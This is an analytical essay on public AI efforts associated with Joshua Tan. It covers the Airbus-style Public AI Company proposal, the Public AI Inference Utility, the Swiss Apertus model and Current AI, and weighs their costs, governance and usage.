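Companies already give advanced models away or sell access for very little, and commercial hosts run open ones at low prices. Tan and colleagues answer that access does not give users control, and that companies can withdraw access. They cite a report that Meta's Llama 4 would be the last of its open family, and Alibaba's withdrawal of free access to a coding tool in April 2026. These cases show that future supply is uncertain, but they show less about models already released, since people can keep using their copies. According to Sanders and Schneier, Singapore's public SEA-LION project first trained small models from scratch and later mostly adapted models from Google and Alibaba, which was cheaper but left it dependent on companies that don't disclose their training data.

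Other critics expect open source to catch up without help. Tan and colleagues reply that in January 2026 one of Meta's Llama models had six million downloads a month on the hosting site Hugging Face, while a comparable model from the nonprofit OLMo project had 170,000. The main nonprofit exceptions, from the group LAION, had used public supercomputers. This is good evidence that public computing can help, but LAION's models connect text with images or sounds, and the same help might not produce a leading language model. Tan and colleagues themselves call the European public language models "unremarkable" beside the best open ones. The Llama figure also slightly weakens their argument, because private money produced the popular open model.

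Tan and colleagues argue that governments should build AI as well as regulate it. They agree with critics that regulation is essential, but say it restrains harmful behaviour without giving anyone a usable model. The white paper compares regulation to a brake that can't steer, and notes that companies sometimes withhold products from regulated markets, as Meta did with a Llama model in the EU. The Financial Times opinion piece *Should the public sector build its own AI?* adds that a government would struggle to force companies to build models that respect particular cultural values.

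This reply is convincing where no company wants to serve a need. AI Sweden trained its GPT-SW3 model because ChatGPT was poor at Swedish, and a law is unlikely to have produced it. The reply is weaker on access, because governments have long made private telephone companies help pay for universal service and could require something similar of AI companies. A public model also doesn't prevent a private company from releasing a dangerous one. Someone still has to regulate that company, and on this point the 2023 argument about experience supports public AI better than the claim that regulation can't steer.

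Finally, public technology projects are often slow, wasteful and open to capture by the interests they are meant to check. Tan and colleagues accept the concern but point to successes such as GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope. They add that governments already spend money on AI and could spend it better. The second point is sound, but the examples are a poor match for public AI. Hubble launched with a flawed mirror and could wait years for a repair because it had no commercial rival. A public chatbot would compete from its first day with companies that keep improving their products.

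Lessig had put the worry about capture more sharply at the Library of Congress, where he said that members of Congress spend 30 to 70 per cent of their time raising money from a tiny group of rich donors, many of them in Silicon Valley, and won't support public AI while that continues. Tan and colleagues name CERN, the European physics laboratory, as a body that resists capture, but good rules inside an institution can't help much if the legislature never funds it.

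### Concentrated power and safety

In public, Tan talks about the dangers of AI mostly in terms of who controls it. On UN Geneva's podcast *AI x Multilateralism*, he and Jacob Taylor of the Brookings Institution argued for shared public systems as an alternative to infrastructure that a few firms own and the public can't hold to account. In a newspaper article, Taylor and Tan (2025) warned that middle-sized countries might otherwise end up watching "AI giants ossify geopolitical fault lines".

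He is modest about what public models can do for now. He told the Financial Times that Apertus was not meant to compete with ChatGPT, and that he hoped it would prove governments can build good models with fairly limited resources. He also told Sanders and Schneier that most countries lack the capacity or the interest to build a large model themselves. If he is right, then unless countries build models together, public AI could leave most of them dependent on a few public developers instead of a few private ones.

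The 2026 paper contains the fullest statement on safety, in the narrower sense, that Tan has co-written. He and his colleagues write that open models are often less safe than closed ones, because testing and monitoring need steady funding that volunteers can't provide, and because developers have already made many of the choices that affect safety by the time they release the weights. They propose making public money conditional on access for auditors. They borrow a four-level scale from the institute AVERI, on which most current audits of private companies are at level one and a level-four audit would be strong enough to support an international treaty. They suggest that public AI could make level three or four normal.

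It could do so only for developers who take the money. The most capable private models, which are likely to pose the largest risks, would stay at level one unless a law required more. Lessig addressed those models more directly in his keynote, saying that companies impose catastrophic risk on everyone else and have too little reason to reduce it. He wanted chips with a built-in way to shut down a dangerous model, even an open one, but Tan and colleagues propose nothing comparable.

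### Public AI as a "normal technology"

Alek Tarkowski, whom the white paper thanks for his help, has since set out a different version of the argument with Felix Sieker in *European Public AI* (Tarkowski and Sieker 2026), written for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. They treat AI as a "normal technology". They accept that it may change society a great deal, but gradually, and they would rather plan for Europe's present dependence on foreign companies than for artificial general intelligence. They think AI is worth public money only where it meets a documented need, and that money spent on it is unavailable for other things. The white paper is far more hopeful, with references to moonshots and to rekindling society's imagination.

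Tarkowski and Sieker's three pillars are open access, public goals and public control. Control can mean oversight, funding or direct provision, which is easier to satisfy than the network's "ultimate control". They want European models to stay open source permanently, but they don't make permanence a separate pillar. They also recommend a family of public models "at or near the frontier". This is in tension with their caution, because frontier models are expensive and they say that many public uses don't need that much computing power. But if AI improves quickly and Europe waits for documented needs, its public models may be out of date by the time it has documented them.

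The two camps differ most over whether a public model must be open. Tarkowski and Sieker consider open source "non-negotiable" because a closed model would create a new dependency. Vincent, Tan and their co-authors allowed in 2023 that a public body might publish statistics about a model and keep some of its weights private. Which position is better depends largely on how dangerous the models become. A government can't recall weights once it has published them, so the case for always publishing is strongest if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

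## The Airbus proposal, the inference service and Current AI

Tan believes most countries can't build a large model alone. They can instead build one together or use one that somebody else has built, and he has worked on both options. In August 2025 he proposed a multinational AI developer modelled on Airbus, the European aircraft maker, and in September he helped launch a website where anyone can use models from public institutions.

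### Why middle powers fall behind

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) addresses "middle powers", countries such as Canada, Germany, Japan and Switzerland that have researchers, supercomputers and public money for AI but no leading AI company. Tan and Jackson's co-authors are Robin Berjon, an independent researcher and Metagov fellow, and the economist Diane Coyle.

Much of the problem is size. By their figures, ChatGPT had about 80 per cent of the world's consumer chatbot market in mid-2025, while Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, had under 4 per cent even in France. Companies like Mistral struggle to raise risk capital or sell abroad, and foreign buyers may take over those that do well. The American chipmaker AMD, for example, bought Finland's Silo AI after Silo benefited from publicly funded supercomputers.

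Governments that fund their own laboratories have different problems. Spending $30 million on a model, or $500 million on a data centre, is too little to challenge the leading companies, and each country repeats its neighbours' work. The laboratories have excellent machines but few people who know how to develop a product, and they are wary of legal risks such as copyright. Tan and colleagues write that the resulting models are "not actually being used".

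They compare five options: importing closed models, importing open ones, backing a national company, funding a national laboratory and joining a research consortium. None gives a country a competitive model, public value and sovereignty together. They credit laboratories and consortia with public value, which is odd if hardly anyone uses the models they build. Building an unused model may train some researchers, but the public gets little else from it.

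### The Public AI Company

In the late 1960s, Europe's aircraft makers were each too small to compete with Boeing. France and Germany, and later Britain and Spain, pooled their money in Airbus and divided the work. Britain made the wings, Germany made the fuselages, Spain made the tail sections, and France handled avionics and final assembly.

Tan and colleagues want middle powers to do something similar through a Public AI Company. Each country would choose a "national entity" to take part, which could be a company such as Mistral, a public laboratory such as the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, or a new partnership. The entities would jointly handle pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. They would also share computing power, expertise, a brand and one API, the interface through which other programs send requests to a model.

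Each country would handle the later stages itself, adapting the shared model to its own languages and culture, running it in its own data centres and consulting its citizens. A Spanish AI company and a Japanese one could each train its own version of the shared model, much as national airlines own and fly the planes that Airbus builds.

The brief gives four arguments for this. The first is that middle powers have enough talent and money between them, but their laboratories compete for funding and prestige and their companies for customers, so governments have to bring them together. The second is that a trained model is largely a public good, which private investors will undersupply. The third is that countries would keep control of the AI they depend on. The fourth is that the company could be large without any one country or firm controlling it, and its members would need systems that work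 together, which would also help smaller businesses.

The collective action argument is the strongest, and it resembles the irrigation problem that Tan had helped to model, where fair sharing lasted only with a monitor and a penalty. The brief relies mostly on choosing partners carefully and giving them a common mission, and proposes no comparable penalty for a government that withholds promised computing power. The argument about control is weaker. A country with its own copy of the shared model could keep using it if the partnership failed, but it couldn't train the next one alone.

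Tan and colleagues also list ways in which AI differs from aircraft. Airbus had a small number of customers, many of them national airlines, so governments could guarantee demand. AI services have hundreds of millions of users, and new models appear every few months. They conclude that governments will have to work mainly on supply, by paying for computers, talent and models. They suggest that public services could commit in advance to using the company's models, but that would replace only part of the demand Airbus could count on. The lack of guaranteed demand is a serious gap in the analogy, because their main complaint about public models is that nobody uses them.

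### What a start would cost

The brief proposes starting with ten people working for three months on existing open models, in cooperation with two laboratories. The work would need about 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one specialised processor). Tan and colleagues estimate that the computing would cost around $150,000, excluding salaries.

In *Why EU’s AI development needs a CERN moment*, a Centre for Future Generations opinion piece from about October 2024, Bálint Pataki and Max Reddel estimate that a world-class AI developer for the European Union would cost €30–35 billion over three years. That is about a third of the EU's seven-year research budget and about 200,000 times the cost of the pilot's computing.

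The two figures differ because the smaller one covers a prototype that serves models other people have trained, while the larger covers a competitor to the leading companies. The cost of the Swiss model Apertus falls in between. According to Sanders and Schneier, its final training run took six million GPU-hours, and experiments may have brought the total to ten million. They value that computing at $36–100 million, assuming commercial rates of $6–10 an hour. At those rates the pilot's processors would cost up to a million dollars, so the brief must be based on much cheaper machines or a generous discount.

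A cheap prototype is a sensible way to find out whether laboratories can cooperate and whether anyone wants the result, but it can't show that governments will pay for the rest. Tan and colleagues write that a consortium backed by several middle powers "would immediately become a global contender". That is far too optimistic, because the group would still have to raise most of the money.

### Politics and safeguards

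They worry most that governments will use the company to support their own national firms. They cite Gaia-X, a European cloud computing project, and Northvolt, a Swedish battery maker that went bankrupt, as examples of politics outweighing commercial sense. To guard against this, they would build the company around a product, let its managers make commercial decisions, and give no country a permanent quota of the work. They would also begin with a handful of laboratories rather than twenty, set clear milestones, and plan how to close the company if it fails.

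Refusing quotas departs from Airbus, where each country built its own part of the plane. It should produce better models, since the work can go to whoever does it best, but it also removes one of the main reasons a parliament might keep paying. The brief also warns about unsteady political and financial support, which delayed the ITER fusion reactor and the Galileo satellite system. If members can close the company after a missed milestone, it will find it hard to plan for the long term, but without that power it may turn into another Northvolt. Tan and colleagues don't settle how much of each risk to accept.

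### A request to the Inference Utility

The Public AI Inference Utility opened on 2 September 2025, within weeks of the brief. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. Metagov runs the service under the name Public AI, with Tan as product lead and the research engineer Joseph Low as technical lead. The brief recommends creating demand for existing open models as a first step, alongside a partner such as the Swiss AI Initiative, and the service does much of this. National supercomputing centres can train such models, but they aren't set up to answer questions from the public day and night.

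Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) describes the parts of the system. Suppose someone in Geneva wants help with a letter to a landlord.

1. The user types the request into a web page adapted from Open WebUI, a chat interface whose code is public.
2. The service adds a "system prompt", a set of standing instructions for the model. Switzerland and Singapore each have their own. A logged-in user can also type a hash sign to bring in material from a national collection of documents, a feature that was still experimental at launch.
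3. A load balancer, which spreads work across machines, sends the request to one of the computing clusters that partners have donated.
4. On that cluster, a program called vLLM runs the chosen model, such as Apertus, and the answer travels back to the web page.

The service doesn't train on conversations or share them by default. Developers can also send requests from their own programs, including through Hugging Face.

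The third step departs from the Airbus plan, in which each country would run models in its own data centres, because the load balancer can send the Geneva letter to a cluster abroad. This makes good use of scarce donations but is awkward for a service that promotes sovereign AI. At launch, Public AI planned to take more account of national laws.

Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) reports that partners supplied over 115,000 GPU-hours on 20 clusters for the first month. That is more than the Airbus brief budgeted for its whole three-month pilot. The donors included Amazon Web Services, the cloud companies Exoscale and Cudo, and public bodies in Switzerland, Singapore and Australia. Sanders and Schneier name Mozilla, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Cultural Innovation as the project's funders. The Future of Life Institute also supported Tan's work on the Airbus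 brief.

### Apertus

The Swiss AI Initiative brings together two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. It released Apertus in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The training text covers more than 1,500 languages, and 40 per cent of it is not in English.

The developers published the weights, data, code and versions of the model from partway through training. They also returned to the websites behind some widely used datasets and removed more than 2.5 million documents whose owners had opted out of AI training. Sanders and Schneier know of no other developer that has gone so far.

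Apertus is much less impressive as a chatbot. The larger version scored 69.6 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scored above 92. Sanders and Schneier compare it with GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT of 2022. By that comparison, Apertus was almost three years behind when it came out. They add that people might still prefer its answers to GPT-5's a third of the time, but they base this on an analysis in which the model with a benchmark score 20 per cent higher was more popular in only 67 per cent of cases. That figure measures how often the higher-scoring model is more popular overall, so it doesn't show how often people would prefer a weaker model's answers.

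Open models in general are much closer to closed ones than Apertus is. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), published in September, reports that the best open model is three points behind the closed leader on a broad index of ability and costs 60 per cent as much. Mozilla puts the usual lag at about four months, though closed models keep a larger lead in professional knowledge work and in finding details in very long documents. The strongest open models come from companies such as Moonshot, which makes K3. Someone who only wants a capable open model therefore has little reason to choose Apertus.

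Apertus has a different advantage because its developers document its training data. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none described its training data as fully as the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A scientist who wants to know why a model behaves as it does, or a public office that has to justify its choice of software, may accept weaker answers to get that information.

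Imanol Schlag, who co-leads Apertus, told Sanders and Schneier in November 2025 that version 1.5 was due in spring 2026 and would handle images and perform better in fields such as law and medicine. Version 2.0 would follow at a larger scale on the same supercomputer. Singapore's SEA-LION project planned to base an upcoming model on Apertus instead of a company's model. This would be a modest example of what the Airbus brief recommends, in which one country pre-trains a model and another adapts it.

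### Users and income

Public AI reported more than 15,000 users and 300 developers in the first week. The minutes of a community call that November, Public AI's *meeting 2025-11-10* (2025), give 1,534 active users, but note that this is "not a very reliable/exact number". The two figures don't establish a decline, because the first probably includes everyone who tried the site during a week of worldwide press coverage, and the minutes don't define "active". Even the higher figure is very small for a service meant for whole countries. One participant, who had helped start Swiss AI Weeks, a series of public events, told the meeting that most people they had spoken to didn't know about Public AI and that audiences sometimes laughed at the model.

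Public AI also learns less from its users than a company would, because it keeps conversations private and so gives up most of the corrections it could train on. By November, users had left about 2,800 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Low described a button that lets people add a conversation to a public dataset and decide how much personal information to include. The button was still a demonstration, but it could help public models learn from the conversations that users agree to share.

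At launch, Public AI planned to provide free access using donated computing and advertising revenue, and hoped governments and institutions would provide steadier support. It was also considering "Plus" and "Pro" versions, which people might get by subscribing or by contributing data, much as volunteers contribute to Wikipedia.

### Access, accountability and permanence

The service's main strength is access, since anyone with an internet connection can use a publicly built model for free without owning a powerful computer. Mozilla is one of the project's funders, but its 2026 survey is useful evidence that this meets a need. Developers put open models into production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and Mozilla attributes this more to the tools for running open models than to the models' quality. But commercial hosts already supply open models on a large scale. In August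 2026, for the first time, an open model received more requests than any other model on OpenRouter, a commercial service that passes requests to many models. A public host is most useful for models like Apertus, which private hosts have less reason to promote.

Accountability has been harder for Public AI, which promises openness about its funding, choice of models and principles, and invites communities to decide what their national system prompt should be. At launch it said that everything was open source, but by November Tan was telling volunteers that some of the cloud services it relied on were not. The dashboard of usage figures was still internal. These faults are forgivable because the service's builders had about six weeks' notice of the Apertus launch.

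A more serious problem is that Swiss voters can't overrule the nonprofit that runs the service or the scientists who build the model. The Apertus team wrote a charter of eleven principles, including personal autonomy and sustainability, and trained the model to follow it, using a model from the Chinese company Alibaba to score the answers. They surveyed about 140 Swiss residents and found that agreement with the principles averaged 97 per cent. Few people would object to principles that broad, and a survey gives nobody the power to change them. The team's distance from politics has some merit, since a government that could steer a chatbot could also slant its answers. The team has said it wants a more democratic process for revising the charter, which would be a better test of public control than the survey.

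The Apertus licence lets anyone keep, change and share a copy of the model, so the current version will survive even if the Swiss lose interest. The service, however, lasts only as long as somebody supplies the computers, and the launch allocation that Public AI announced covered a single month. Advertising might bring in steadier money, but it would also give the service a reason to hold people's attention, which Lessig had warned about.

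Tan and colleagues offer a better answer in an appendix to the Airbus brief. They propose treating AI as a utility, like water or electricity. Regulators let a water company earn a limited return on its pipes and treatment plants, and in exchange it has to serve everyone at a controlled price. An AI utility would earn its return on computers and data, and would have to offer the public an affordable API. Models go out of date much faster than pipes, so the regulator might let the utility recover its costs in two or three years. This arrangement would give the service a reliable income without advertising, but it needs a government willing to license and regulate the utility. A new Swiss cooperative, the Swiss Public Inference Utility, plans to work with the Apertus team and could become a candidate for such a licence.

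### Current AI

Current AI, where Tan now has a senior technical post, has much more money than Metagov. Stanciuc (2026), in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*, reports that France gave it €100 million and that the Ford and MacArthur foundations, Google's DeepMind and the software company Salesforce also backed it. Commitments exceed $400 million, towards a goal of $2.5 billion over five years. Commitments had hardly grown since the July 2025 post, when Current AI was still looking for its first chief executive, and the organisation had only just started spending.

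Current AI's $400 million would pay for the computing behind at least four models like Apertus. But it is little more than one per cent of what the Centre for Future Generations thinks a world-class developer would need, so Current AI isn't a substitute for the Airbus plan.

Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, previously ran Mozilla's AI strategy and founded an educational hardware company. She wants a "public option" for AI that is as free and open as the web, and stresses that her backers are "funders" who expect no financial return. That removes one source of pressure, but DeepMind and Salesforce sell AI themselves, and a nonprofit hoping for another grant might hesitate to compete with them.

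Current AI's first joint project is Suno Sutra, a handheld device that responds to speech and works without an internet connection. *Making AI for everyone*, Current AI and Kalpa Impact's invitation to an event at the 2026 India AI Impact Summit, describes it as a device with which communities can make AI tools in their own languages. Digital Watch's report on the session, *Inclusive AI*, names Bhashini, the Indian government's language technology programme, as the source of the device's models. Current AI and Bhashini have since opened a competition for new uses and better hardware, according to *Digital India Bhashini Division, Current AI and Kalpa Impact launch VYOMA Innovation*.

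The device could reach people the Inference Utility can't, because the Utility needs a connection. It may also last longer without support, since nobody has to pay a data centre for each answer. But its users get a smaller model, because a handheld computer can't run anything the size of the larger Apertus.

It is unclear what Tan has contributed to any of this. His profiles at Harvard's Ash Center and the Berkman Klein Center list his post at Current AI but don't describe his work there. The device is consistent with his long-held wish for communities to control their own tools, but this doesn't show that he was responsible for it.
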